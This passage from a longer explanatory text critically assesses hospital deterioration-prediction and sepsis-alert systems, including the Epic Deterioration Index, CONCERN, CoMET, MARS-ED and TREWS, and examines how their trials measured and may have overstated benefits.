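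Because the model's accuracy was so limited, the team did not want staff to assume that a patient scoring 80 was in more danger than one scoring 70. It planned to hide the number and tell staff that the patient had a "1 in 5 chance" of needing the rapid response team or intensive care in the next 6 to 18 hours. The design included a flag on the patient list, a banner in the chart and a message to mobile devices. The banner and message explained what high risk meant, how accurate the model was and what to do next.

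Staff had to work out for themselves why the patient was at risk. After checking that the alert made sense, the nurse and doctor were to meet for a short "huddle" with a checklist:

- Agree on the likely reason for the deterioration.
- Check vital signs, breathing and oxygen needs, intravenous access, and the patient's wishes about resuscitation.
- Agree on changes to care, such as a critical care consultation.
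- Agree on what to do if the patient gets worse.

The checklist required a discussion but no particular treatment. Stanford introduced the alerts and huddles on four general medical units between January and October 2021.

### Regression discontinuity

Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* using regression discontinuity, which takes advantage of the threshold being arbitrary. A patient whose score peaks at 64.8 is hardly different from one whose score peaks at 65.2, but only the second patient's nurse and doctor receive an alert. If outcomes change abruptly at 65, the alert and the huddle are the most likely cause.

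The researchers took each patient's highest score before any escalation or death. They then fitted a straight line to the outcomes of patients below 65 and another to those above:

escalation = a + τ × D + b × (s − 65) + c × D × (s − 65),

where s is the highest score and D is 1 for patients at 65 or above and 0 for the others. The expected escalation rate just below the threshold is a, and b and c let the two lines have different slopes. The effect is τ, the gap between the lines at exactly 65. If the lower line reached 40% at that point and the upper line started at 30%, for example, τ would be −10 percentage points.

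Patients get less weight the further their scores are from the threshold. With the range of 7 points that Gallo and colleagues chose, a patient with a score of 66 gets a weight of six sevenths, a patient at 71 gets one seventh, and a patient at 72 or above gets none. Unlike propensity score weighting, the method does not depend on a complete record, because patients on either side of 65 should also be similar in ways that were not recorded.

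### Fewer escalations at Stanford

Of the 9,938 patients admitted to the four units by November 2022, 963 had a highest score within 7 points of the threshold. The table shows the estimated change at 65.

| Outcome | Change (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any escalation (rapid response call, intensive care transfer or cardiac arrest) | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| Intensive care transfer | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
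| Rapid response call or cardiac arrest | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
| Any escalation or death | −7.0 | −16.6 to 2.6 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |

Stanford avoided about one escalation for every ten patients at the threshold, but the confidence interval runs from one in five to one in 125. The interval for deaths includes a reduction of up to 6.4 percentage points, which is larger than the reduction New Jersey later reported, so the result does not rule out a benefit, although it is often read as showing none.

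Several checks support the main result. Age and long-term illness did not change abruptly at a score of 65. Gallo and colleagues also repeated the analysis on patients whose scores no clinician had seen because their unit had not started the programme or was not part of it. Escalations in that group were 2.7 points higher above the threshold, with an interval from 3.7 points lower to 9.1 higher, so the drop did not appear without the alerts. The main result is still fragile, because its interval includes zero when the analysis includes scores more than 9 points from 65.

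Using each patient's highest score creates another problem, because an alert can affect that score. Suppose an alert at 66 leads to treatment that stops a patient's score from rising to 80. He is then counted in the group just above the threshold of 65, but without the alert he would have been outside the comparison. As a result, the groups on either side of the threshold may no longer be alike. The researchers saw no unusual cluster of patients at the threshold, and they expect any such bias to make the benefit look smaller.

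Escalations could also have fallen without patients being less ill. A doctor who has just reviewed a patient with the nurse may see no reason to call the rapid response team, or the conversation about resuscitation may establish that the patient doesn't want intensive care. The second explanation would fit the smaller fall in the combined outcome of escalation or death, since a patient who chose comfort care and died would still count there. The estimates are too imprecise to show how much of the 10.4-point fall in escalations came from patients getting better.

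The result applies only to patients with scores near 65. Gallo and colleagues suggest that an alert may be redundant for patients with much higher scores, because staff can already see that those patients are deteriorating.

### New Jersey's page to the rapid response team

RWJBarnabas began testing the index at its main teaching hospital in New Brunswick in February 2023. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a committee found the index oversensitive and divided the scores into green, yellow and red bands, with red starting at 60. The committee decided to alert the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or attending doctor, to limit the burden on ward staff and avoid delays. The team receives each red alert as a text message that includes the main reason for the alert.

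*RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes software that sends no page if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. The first pilot started in May 2023. Three more hospitals with differently staffed teams joined later that year, and the whole health system followed in March 2024.

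Thomas Nahass and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that the study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. Rapid response activations rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of their hospital stays after the programme began, and deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

After adjustment for differences in patient risk, the odds ratio for death was 0.82. This is an 18% reduction in the odds of death, which Pennic describes as an 18% reduction in mortality. From a starting death rate of 23.1%, it would bring the rate down to about 19.8%, a relative reduction of 14%. The unadjusted figures imply an odds ratio of 0.76, so differences between the patients explained about a quarter of the apparent improvement.

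The announcement gives neither a confidence interval for the odds ratio nor the share of stays that generated a page. Even after the change, most high-risk stays had no rapid response activation. Some patients would have been exempt from paging, and team members may have handled other pages by reading the chart or phoning the ward.

### Whether the paging reduced deaths

The hospitals did not assign patients or wards to paging at random, and several other things changed in the same years. By June 2024, deaths at RWJBarnabas had fallen by 20% in two years, according to *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, from AONL, an association of nurse leaders. Paging covered almost no patients in the first of those two years, and most of the hospitals had been using it for only about three months by the end of the second. The 20% figure may cover different patients from the *NEJM AI* study,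 but it suggests that mortality was already falling for other reasons. AONL mentions two possible reasons, a new sepsis alert and a process for reviewing deaths.

RWJBarnabas also trained its staff to use the index. The researchers think that education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and pages to the team probably all contributed. Risk adjustment can't separate their effects, because it corrects for differences between patients, not for improvements in care introduced with the software.

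The study's definition of high-risk patients could also have lowered the death rate. Patients counted as high-risk if their score reached the red band, and the score depends partly on what nurses record. Suppose 1,000 patients reached the band before the programme and 231 died. If trained nurses then took more observations, they might pick up brief abnormalities in another 242 patients who were never in real danger. The same 231 deaths among 1,242 patients would give a death rate of 18.6%, the reported figure, although nobody had been saved. Adjustment would probably remove part of this effect. The concern is greater than usual here because RWJBarnabas was still installing Epic's record system, with completion due in October 2024, so recording habits were changing anyway.

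The number of team visits is another reason for doubt. Activations rose by about 12 per 100 high-risk stays, while deaths fell by 4.5 per 100, or roughly 3.3 after adjustment. If the additional visits accounted for the whole adjusted reduction, more than one in four of them would have had to save a life, which is a lot to expect of any team. In Minnesota, Byrd and colleagues reviewed the charts of 50 patients who deteriorated and found no case that staff could clearly have prevented. But teams in New Jersey may have reached some patients earlier than they otherwise would have, and the count of activations would not capture that benefit.

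Epic's *Saving Lives with AI* (2022) also credits the index with 22% lower mortality at a Novant Health facility and an estimated 153 lives saved in 11 months. This result has the same weaknesses because there was no comparison group.

RWJBarnabas could test the paging with Stanford's method. After the launch, patients whose scores peaked at 58 or 62 had the same trained staff in the same months, but only those who peaked at 62 triggered pages. A sudden drop in deaths at a score of 60 would be much better evidence that the paging worked than the overall fall in deaths. The New Jersey programme as a whole may well have saved lives, but the size of the benefit is uncertain and the share due to the index is unknown.

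### Fewer deaths with a middling score

The index's limited accuracy doesn't rule out a real benefit. Its AUROC covers all thresholds, including low ones that no hospital would use for paging. Before the programme, almost a quarter of the New Jersey patients who reached the red band died in hospital, so the team was responding to very ill people even if the index missed many others. A missed patient still gets the usual care and is no worse off than before, unless staff take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

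The index also predicts death better than its overall accuracy suggests. In Minnesota, its AUROC for the next 24 hours was 0.877 for death and 0.719 for transfer to intensive care. Transfers are far more common than deaths, so they largely determine the combined AUROC.

The response matters as much as the score. Suppose 100 patients on a ward will deteriorate. If an accurate score flags 60 of them and the response helps one flagged patient in 20, the hospital prevents three deteriorations. If a weaker score flags only 30 but the response helps one in five, the hospital prevents six. Using the accurate score with the more effective response would prevent 12, so New Jersey's results are no reason to stop looking for a better score.

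### Why escalations moved in opposite directions

| | Stanford | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 65 | 60 |
| Who receives the alert | The patient's nurse and doctor | The rapid response team |
| Response | A joint review with a checklist | An assessment by the team |
| Comparison | Patients just above and just below 65 | High-risk patients before and after |
| Main change in escalation | 10.4 points fewer rapid response calls, intensive care transfers or arrests | 12.2 points more rapid response activations |
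| Intensive care transfers | 7.5 points fewer, not statistically significant | No significant increase |
| Deaths | 0.4 points fewer, not statistically significant | 4.5 points fewer before adjustment |

The contrast comes mostly from the role of the rapid response team. At Stanford, the ward's own nurse and doctor responded to the alert, and a later call to the team counted as a sign that they had not prevented the deterioration. In New Jersey, the team itself responded to the alert, so a call to the team would count as evidence that the alert was being used, and a working programme would almost inevitably produce more calls.

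The two studies' results for intensive care transfers are easier to compare, and they do not conflict. The Stanford study estimated a reduction that could be due to chance, and the New Jersey study found no significant rise. The New Jersey result is equally compatible with earlier visits having no effect on transfers, although Pennic takes it as proof that they prevent unnecessary ones.

Other hospitals' results are just as mixed. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of earlier reviews, found that before-and-after studies of early warning scores tend to report changed patterns of escalation but no consistent reduction.

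RWJBarnabas now plans to look for patients whose scores are rising quickly but have not yet reached the red band, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. This would probably increase activations again, since the team would be visiting patients earlier. To find out whether those visits help, the hospitals would need to track cardiac arrests and deaths among all their ward patients, including those the index never flags.

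## Risk shown without a required response: the CONCERN trial

Kaiser Permanente, St. Michael's and Stanford all told staff what to do after an alert. The CONCERN Early Warning System shows a coloured icon beside the patient's name, and nurses and doctors decide how to respond. It estimates risk mainly from how closely nurses are watching a patient, and its name comes from "COmmunicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs" (registered nurses). In a randomised trial on 74 hospital units, the rate of death was 36% lower where staff could see the icon, although the trial counted deaths in an unusual way. Two other randomised trials of risk scores without a required response found no measurable benefit.

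### Closer watching as a sign of worry

A nurse may notice that a patient is paler than yesterday, or that his blood pressure recovers more slowly after she turns him, even though his vital signs still look acceptable. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, start from the premise that a worried nurse checks on a patient more often. The extra checks appear in the record even if she never writes that she is worried.

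The supplement to the trial paper, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024), gives two examples. A nurse might take vital signs every two hours on a unit that requires them every six. Or she might withhold a dose of metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because the patient's pulse is about 60 when it is usually about 90. A pulse of 60 adds no points to NEWS, but her decision shows that she considers it abnormal for this patient.

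CONCERN's inputs describe how often nurses measure each vital sign, which scheduled drugs they withhold, what they add in comments and notes, and when they do it. Timing matters because a full set of observations may be routine at 8 a.m. but not at 3 a.m.

The researchers trained gradient-boosted trees on records from 217,166 hospital stays between 2015 and 2019. The model uses the past 24 hours of a patient's record to predict whether the patient will deteriorate in the next 24. Deterioration includes sepsis, cardiac arrest, death and unplanned transfer to intensive care. CONCERN combines several models and uses those that best fit the patient's situation, such as five hours into an intensive care stay on a Friday night.

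On past records, CONCERN's average AUROC was about 0.95. Rossetti and colleagues also cite earlier research in which CONCERN identified deterioration 42 hours sooner than other leading scores. Such an early warning falls outside the 24 hours the model is meant to predict, so the model may be identifying patients who are generally frail or ill as well as those who have begun to decline.

### The icon and the screen behind it

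The software updates the score every hour, starting 24 hours after admission. A green, yellow or red icon for low, increased or high risk appears on the patient list that nurses and prescribers see when they log in. The software does not show pop-ups or page clinicians. Double-clicking the icon opens a screen with the factors behind the score, its trend over up to 72 hours, and the patient's risk relative to other patients in the hospital. Clicking on a factor, such as the frequency of vital signs, shows the underlying data. During the trial, the hospitals kept their existing rules on when to escalate care.

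### A nurse's worry as an explanation

An icon may turn red because nurses have been checking the patient unusually often. This explanation describes the calculation accurately but does not identify an illness. In MedROAD, the intensive-care system described earlier, explanations based on record-keeping were a weakness because doctors learned little about the patient from them. Such explanations are more useful in CONCERN because a doctor with 20 patients may not know that a nurse has gone back to one of them six times overnight.

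*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, a paper on the thinking behind CONCERN, argues that a nurse's concern is a valid reason to intervene before vital signs change. It adds that this concern is hard to see in electronic records. Colleagues rarely look at the comments nurses attach to readings, and the record has no equivalent of a coloured note on the front of a paper chart.

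A nurse's worry is a limited but practical explanation for an alert, because it leads the doctor to someone who can say more. If asked, the nurse might say that the patient was joking yesterday and can't follow a conversation today. The nurse learns almost nothing from the icon, though it may support her when she calls a doctor who wants to hear abnormal numbers.

Nurses may check a patient often because a doctor ordered it, not because they are worried, and that doctor already knows about the patient. On a short-staffed night, a worried nurse may have no time for extra checks, and her patient's icon may stay green. A red icon could also set off the feedback loop described earlier, in which alerts prompt more checks. The researchers had allowed for a new version of the model every three months in case nurses' habits changed, but after an interim analysis at the first site, they kept the same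 version throughout.

### The trial

The trial took place at four hospitals in two health systems in the northeastern United States. It ran for a year at each system, starting in October 2020 at one and October 2021 at the other. The researchers randomly assigned 37 units to show the icon and 37 to usual care. Of the 74 units, 21 were intensive care units, so the trial did not test CONCERN on general wards alone. After exclusions, the analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays. The paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, but the table uses the preprint's counts and ratios.

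| First event in the stay | With icon (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 181 | 265 | 0.644 (0.532–0.778) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.925 (0.861–0.993) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.843 (0.658–1.080) |
| Unanticipated transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.249 (1.093–1.426) |

A hazard ratio compares the rates at which an event occurs over time, so a ratio of 0.644 means a death rate about 36% lower. NEJM Journal Watch reports unadjusted mortality of 0.55% and 0.95%, or one fewer death per 250 patients.

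Stays were also 4% shorter, a smaller reduction than first reported. The preprint's text gives a reduction of 11.2%, although its rate ratio of 0.914 implies about 9%. A 2026 correction to the published paper changed the ratio to 0.96 (interval 0.93 to 0.99), according to Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*.

### Deaths as a first event

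The trial did not count every death in hospital, because the analysis stopped at each patient's first event. A patient who developed sepsis on Monday and died on Thursday counted only as a case of sepsis. The preprint's totals confirm this, since the four events in the table and the live discharges add up to the number of stays in each group.

In each group, just under 2,100 patients had sepsis, a cardiac arrest or a transfer as their first event. The preprint does not report how many of them later died, and that number could change the result considerably. If 20% of them died in each group, total mortality would be about 1.8% with the icon and 2.4% without it. Before adjustment, that is a reduction of about 26%, compared with 42% when only first events count. If 30% of them died in the icon group and 20% in the other, total mortality would not differ between the groups.

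This matters especially because the icon group had more transfers. Suppose a doctor sees a red icon and moves a patient to intensive care, where the patient dies two days later. The patient counts as a transfer, but without the icon he might have died on the ward and counted as a death. In that case, the icon would have reduced the number of deaths counted without saving his life.

The exclusions could have a similar effect. Rossetti and colleagues left out patients who received palliative or comfort care, or who had an order against resuscitation or intubation, before any event. A conversation about a dying patient's wishes could lead to such care or such an order and so remove the death from the count, as with CHARTwatch's unanticipated deaths. Kaiser's measure, deaths within 30 days, would avoid both problems if it covered every patient admitted to the units. The CONCERN researchers promised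 to share anonymised data, so an outside group may be able to check at least the deaths that followed other events.

### Patients who changed units

Many patients in the trial moved between units with the icon and units without it. The researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of the 12-hour shift in which it occurred. If a patient spent three days on a ward with the icon, moved to one without it and died there the next day, the death was counted in the usual-care group.

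This weakens the randomisation, because staff decide where patients go partly by how ill they are. Randomisation also happened to assign 12 of the 21 intensive care units to usual care and 9 to the icon group. Patients in usual care had slightly more long-term illness. The analysis adjusted for both differences, but it accounted for intensive care only by recording whether a patient was there, and some intensive care units treat much sicker patients than others. Analysing patients by the first unit they entered would have kept the random assignment intact but diluted any real effect.

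The confidence intervals also look too narrow. If all 446 deaths were independent of one another, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio would be roughly

√(1/181 + 1/265) = 0.096,

which gives an interval from 0.53 to 0.78. That is the interval in the preprint, and the same calculation reproduces those for sepsis and transfers. Rossetti and colleagues say that they accounted for similarity between patients on the same unit, but doing so seems to have made almost no difference.

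Such similarity usually multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of patients per unit and r is the correlation between them. With about 820 stays per unit, an r of 0.0054 would widen the interval for deaths enough to reach 1, meaning no effect. Patients on the same unit could plausibly have a correlation that small, though adjustment for illness and intensive care would remove some of the similarity. The trial is still better evidence of benefit than a before-and-after study, but the true reduction in deaths is probably smaller than 36%, and much less certain than the interval suggests.

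### Earlier rescue or extra load

Rossetti and colleagues interpret the additional transfers as earlier rescue. The adjusted ratios imply about 100 more transfers than expected in the icon group and about 100 fewer deaths. The transfers alone could explain the fall in deaths only if nearly every additional transfer saved a life, which is not believable. Staff must also have treated patients earlier on the wards, or the method of counting and differences between the units produced part of the reduction.

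The CONCERN trial's preprint does not report how often staff opened the screen behind the icon, whether doctors came sooner, or which treatments they gave. The hospitals used presentations, pocket cards and posters to train staff on the icon, and this training may have made staff more alert to deterioration in general. Doctors who work on several units could have carried that alertness to usual-care patients, making the measured effect smaller.

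A hundred extra transfers in 33,000 stays is about three per 1,000. That increase could be worth accepting for fewer deaths, but a full intensive care unit has to delay or turn away someone else. Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial enthusiastically for JournalFeed, advises hospitals to add intensive care capacity before adopting such a system.

To tell whether transfers rescued patients or only added to intensive care's workload, researchers would need to know how ill the patients were on arrival and what happened to them there. Severity on arrival would not be enough, since less severe illness could mean either that staff acted early or that the patients never needed intensive care. Yin and colleagues recommend considering transfers alongside deaths, cardiac arrests, organ support and measures of delay.

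### A display on a cardiology ward

Another display, from software called CoMET, did not improve outcomes on an 85-bed cardiology and heart surgery ward at the University of Virginia. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, tested it on 10,422 inpatient visits.

CoMET combines heart rhythm and breathing data from continuous monitoring with laboratory results and vital signs, and updates its risk score every 15 minutes. The trial's protocol, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021), divided the ward into 14 groups of rooms and randomly reassigned them every two months to be with or without the display. In rooms with the display, the score appeared on monitors and in the vital-signs chart, and research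 coordinators brought it up on ward rounds. If it rose by 2 or more within three hours, the protocol suggested, but did not require, that a nurse assess the patient and consider calling a doctor. The researchers expected each nurse to see such a rise about once every three shifts, so alert fatigue was unlikely.

The main outcome was the number of hours, up to 21 days, without death, cardiac arrest, emergency surgery, emergency intubation or an emergency transfer to intensive care. Keim-Malpass and colleagues found no difference between the groups. The score did contain some information about risk, since patients with a large spike stayed in hospital for an average of 6.8 days, compared with 3.4 for those without one.

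The trial could have missed a benefit. Clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of beds with the display, and sicker patients tended to go to the beds that had it. The analysis stopped following patients when they moved, so beds without the display lost some of their sickest patients before anything went wrong. This would make usual care look better than it was, and Yin and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias for this reason. The moves also suggest clinicians valued the display, even though patients did not measurably benefit.

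### An accurate score that changed one plan

In the MARS-ED trial at Maastricht University Medical Center in the Netherlands, emergency doctors saw a patient's RISKINDEX score after assessing the patient and making a preliminary plan. RISKINDEX uses age, sex and routine blood tests to predict death within 31 days. According to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned 644 patients to have their scores shown to their doctors and 659 to usual care.

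RISKINDEX had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the doctors' own judgement. The doctors gave that judgement by answering questions such as whether they would be surprised if the patient died within 31 days. Yet they changed the treatment plan for only one of the 644 patients. Forty-five patients died in each group, and admissions and length of stay were similar.

The score almost never changed the doctor's plan, even though it was higher than the doctor expected in 26.6% of cases, or roughly 170 patients, so agreement between doctor and software does not explain the result. A more likely reason is that the doctors had already seen the blood tests and chosen a treatment, and a higher risk of death within a month did not suggest a different one. The trial was too small to rule out a difference in deaths, but the score had little opportunity to cause one because it so rarely changed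 treatment.

### Messages between staff

CONCERN infers staff's worry from their behaviour. In *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues (2026) looked for worry in the text messages that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee sent to one another's pagers. They collected about 1.5 million messages from 111,346 hospital stays between 2018 and 2021.

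A language model converts each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A recurrent neural network then processes the ten most recent messages in order, along with the patient's age and time since admission. The researchers removed messages from the three hours before each deterioration to keep the model from simply detecting a call for help.

For predicting rapid response calls, unplanned transfers and cardiac arrests within 12 hours, the message model had an AUROC of 0.724, compared with 0.773 for the Epic Deterioration Index and 0.797 for the two combined. At nearly the same specificity (about 98%), the combination detected 25% of events and the index alone detected 17%, so the messages seem to add information that the index lacks. The comparison may favour the combination because it made predictions only when a new message arrived. No message arrived in the 12 hours before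 28% of the deteriorations, or in the six hours before 54%.

A message also differs from an extra set of vital signs in that the nurse has already told someone about the patient. Arvelo and colleagues intend the predictions for rapid response teams, who would not otherwise see the messages. The model could help when a ward doctor is too busy to answer or underestimates what the nurse has written. So far, the researchers have tested it only on past records.

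### Why one display might work and another fail

Part of the contrast may come from the trials themselves, because CONCERN's method of counting probably exaggerates its benefit and the movement of patients in Virginia could have hidden a benefit there. Yin and colleagues' pooled odds ratio for death with predictive software, which does not include CONCERN, is 1.22, with an interval from 0.61 to 2.31 that is compatible with both benefit and harm.

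Studies of voluntary responses can also mislead. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* describes 2,906 ward patients with alerts that staff were free to ignore. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours, and in 2.07% of the rest. But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone came, would count among the rest, which would make the response look beneficial even if it did nothing.

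If the displays do differ in their effects, visibility is unlikely to be the reason. The Virginia score was on monitors and came up on rounds, and the Maastricht doctors saw the score for each patient. Both were harder to overlook than a coloured icon on a list. Sending alerts directly to staff does not guarantee a benefit either. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of hospital tools, includes a 2013 randomised trial by Bailey and colleagues in which real-time alerts to the nurse manager did not change deaths or transfers to intensive care.

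A better explanation is that a display helps when someone who can act learns something new from it in time. The Maastricht doctors already had the blood results and a plan. CONCERN's icon could alert a doctor to a nurse's worry before the doctor had made a decision about it, and asking the nurse was an easy next step. CoMET also offered new information, since nobody can calculate subtle changes in heart rhythm by eye. But a nurse who saw the score rise still had to work out whether the patient was bleeding, infected or in heart failure.

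The Virginia protocol cites an earlier trial in more than 3,000 very premature babies, in which displaying a score based on heart rate lowered mortality by 20%. The main danger to those babies was sepsis, so a rising score suggested a particular test and treatment. CONCERN's icon is no more specific than CoMET's score, so specificity cannot explain CONCERN's better result. If that result is confirmed, the most likely reason is conversations between doctors and nurses, which the CONCERN trial did not measure.

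## Alerts for sepsis and earlier antibiotics: TREWS

Most ward alerts leave staff to work out what is wrong with the patient. A sepsis alert instead identifies a suspected condition whose standard treatment works better the sooner it starts. If alerts save lives by prompting earlier treatment, the effect should be easiest to find in sepsis.

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, is among the most closely studied sepsis alerts. Patients died less often when a clinician promptly confirmed the alert, but that comparison was not randomised. SCREEN, a Saudi trial of a much simpler alert, randomised wards and found fewer deaths only after statistical adjustment.

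### Sepsis and its treatment

Sepsis, or organ failure caused by infection, affects at least 1.7 million American adults each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. Sepsis is easy to miss because many other illnesses also cause fever and a fast pulse.

Staff treat sepsis with a "bundle" of steps, which they should begin within three hours under the American hospital quality measure SEP-1. They measure lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen, and take blood cultures to identify any microbe. They give antibiotics that work against many bacteria, without waiting for the culture results. If the patient's blood pressure is low or lactate is very high, they also give 30 ml of intravenous fluid per kilogram of body weight, or about two litres for a 70 kg adult. That much fluid can harm a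 patient with heart failure or kidney disease, so doctors have a reason to hesitate when the diagnosis is uncertain.

CIDRAP reports that each hour of delay can reduce survival by 8%. The loss is probably smaller in patients who are not in shock.

### The TREWS alert and its reasons

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes TREWS as it ran at a 285-bed community hospital. Its developers trained the model on five years of records from three hospitals. The model uses vital signs, laboratory results, clinical notes, procedures, medical history and past medication. It leaves out antibiotics, so an antibiotic order cannot directly raise the score, whereas it could in Epic's original sepsis model.

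The model looks for several types of sepsis and accounts for long-term conditions that resemble it. For example, a patient with chronic kidney disease always has high creatinine, which could cause a simple rule to wrongly flag new organ failure. Before switching TREWS on at each hospital, the team set the alert threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases in that hospital's past records.

The alert appears as an icon on the patient list, without a pop-up or pager message. Clicking it opens a page in the patient's chart with sections for the nurse's assessment, the doctor's evaluation, and treatment. The doctor can confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives, and can order tests and drugs from the same page. A nurse can screen the alert first and pass it on.

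The page lists the measurements that went into the model and puts a star beside the most important ones. To rank them, the software replaces one value at a time with the population average and recalculates the risk:

importance of input i = size of [ f(x) − f(x with input i set to its average) ],

where f(x) is the patient's predicted risk. If a patient's risk is 40% and would be 22% with an average lactate, lactate has an importance of 18 points.

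This is quicker to calculate than Shapley values, but it also works poorly when inputs carry the same information. If two kidney readings are both abnormal and either is enough to raise the risk, replacing one barely changes the risk, so neither gets a star. The ranking depends on the size of the change, not its direction, so a star could mark a reassuring result.

Clinicians seem to have made little use of the stars. Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and 7 nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months, and found that they had little time to explore such features. Some wrongly thought the software checked readings against fixed limits. The interviewees did not expect that understanding its logic in an individual case would change their decisions. They trusted the software because they had watched it work, colleagues had recommended it, and there was evidence that the developers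 had validated it on similar patients.

Clinicians also wanted to confirm the alert at the bedside. At their request, this version waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, even if the predicted risk was already high. This gave doctors something to verify but lost some of the lead time a prediction is meant to provide. When interviewers asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians suggested trial evidence, or seeing patients develop sepsis after they had dismissed the alert.

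### How clinicians responded to the alerts

Johns Hopkins researchers published three papers on TREWS in 2022, covering clinicians' use of the alerts, patients' outcomes and the interviews. The study of clinicians' use followed five hospitals from April 2018 to March 2020. TREWS screened 469,419 emergency visits and hospital stays and raised an alert in 31,591 of them. It flagged 8,033 of the 9,805 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 82%. About one in four patients with an alert had sepsis.

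Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, including 73% within three hours. Henry and colleagues note that most other systems either get responses to only 6% to 45% of alerts or need dedicated staff to handle them. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

With these figures, we can apply the earlier test for alert fatigue and compare how staff treat true and false alerts. Clinicians confirmed 71% of the evaluated alerts for patients with sepsis and, by calculation, about 25% of the others, so they were clearly not clicking at random. The difference is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers identified sepsis partly from orders that showed a suspected infection, and a doctor who confirms an alert is likely to place such orders.

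Emergency department staff were 22% more likely to evaluate an alert within three hours, as were clinicians who had recently used TREWS. Clinicians evaluated alerts less promptly on units that had received many in the previous day. They were more likely to dismiss an alert for a patient with sepsis if the patient lacked the typical symptoms, was severely ill in other ways, or triggered the alert in the evening or at night. An alert could add most to a doctor's own judgement when the patient lacks typical symptoms.

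### Earlier antibiotics after a confirmed alert

The researchers studied antibiotic timing in 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within 24 hours after it. The median time from alert to antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter (95% interval 1.66 to 2.00) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when clinicians dismissed it or did not evaluate it in that time. Evaluation within three hours, whatever its conclusion, was associated with a reduction of 1.12 hours.

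The researchers adjusted for age, long-term illness, severity of acute illness, symptoms of sepsis, and conditions that could suggest another diagnosis or make a doctor wary of giving fluids. They also adjusted for the time of day, how busy the unit was, and the clinician's experience with TREWS.

Even with perfect adjustment for those factors, the 1.85 hours would not be the effect of the alert. Clinicians confirm or dismiss an alert according to whether they believe the patient has sepsis, and doctors give antibiotics sooner to patients they believe have it, with or without software. To measure what TREWS added, the researchers would have needed similar patients whose doctors received no alert.

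### The 18% lower death rate

The outcomes paper compared mortality in the same way. It found that patients with sepsis whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours were about 18% less likely to die in hospital than those whose alerts clinicians did not confirm in that time. Healthcare Dive reports that the first group also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the 18% is not the reduction a hospital could expect from installing TREWS. Such a difference could arise even if the software did nothing. Suppose 100 patients have obvious sepsis and 10 die, while another 100 have sepsis along with a confusing illness and 20 die. Doctors confirm the alerts for 80 of the obvious cases and 40 of the confusing ones.

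| | Alert confirmed | Alert not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious cases | 80 patients, 8 deaths | 20 patients, 2 deaths |
| Confusing cases | 40 patients, 8 deaths | 60 patients, 12 deaths |
| All | 120 patients, 16 deaths (13.3%) | 80 patients, 14 deaths (17.5%) |

In this example, mortality is 24% lower among patients with confirmed alerts, even though confirmation did not affect anyone's chance of survival. Comparing obvious cases only with other obvious cases would remove the difference. The Johns Hopkins researchers attempted this kind of correction by adjusting for how patients presented and how ill they were. Like propensity score weighting, this adjustment cannot account for factors missing from the record. The bias could instead make confirmation look less helpful than it was, if doctors confirmed the most dangerous cases first.

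Staffing is another possible explanation, because an overstretched team may answer alerts late and also give worse care. Roy Adams, one of the researchers, said in Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* that such factors had little effect on how clinicians responded. The study of clinicians' use mostly supports him. The number of new admissions made no measurable difference, although the number of recent alerts did.

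Suchi Saria, who led the research, founded Bayesian Health, which sells the system. She and Johns Hopkins both hold equity in the company. The TREWS studies are good evidence that clinicians will use a sepsis alert, but weaker evidence that it saves lives.

### SCREEN, a randomised trial of a simple alert

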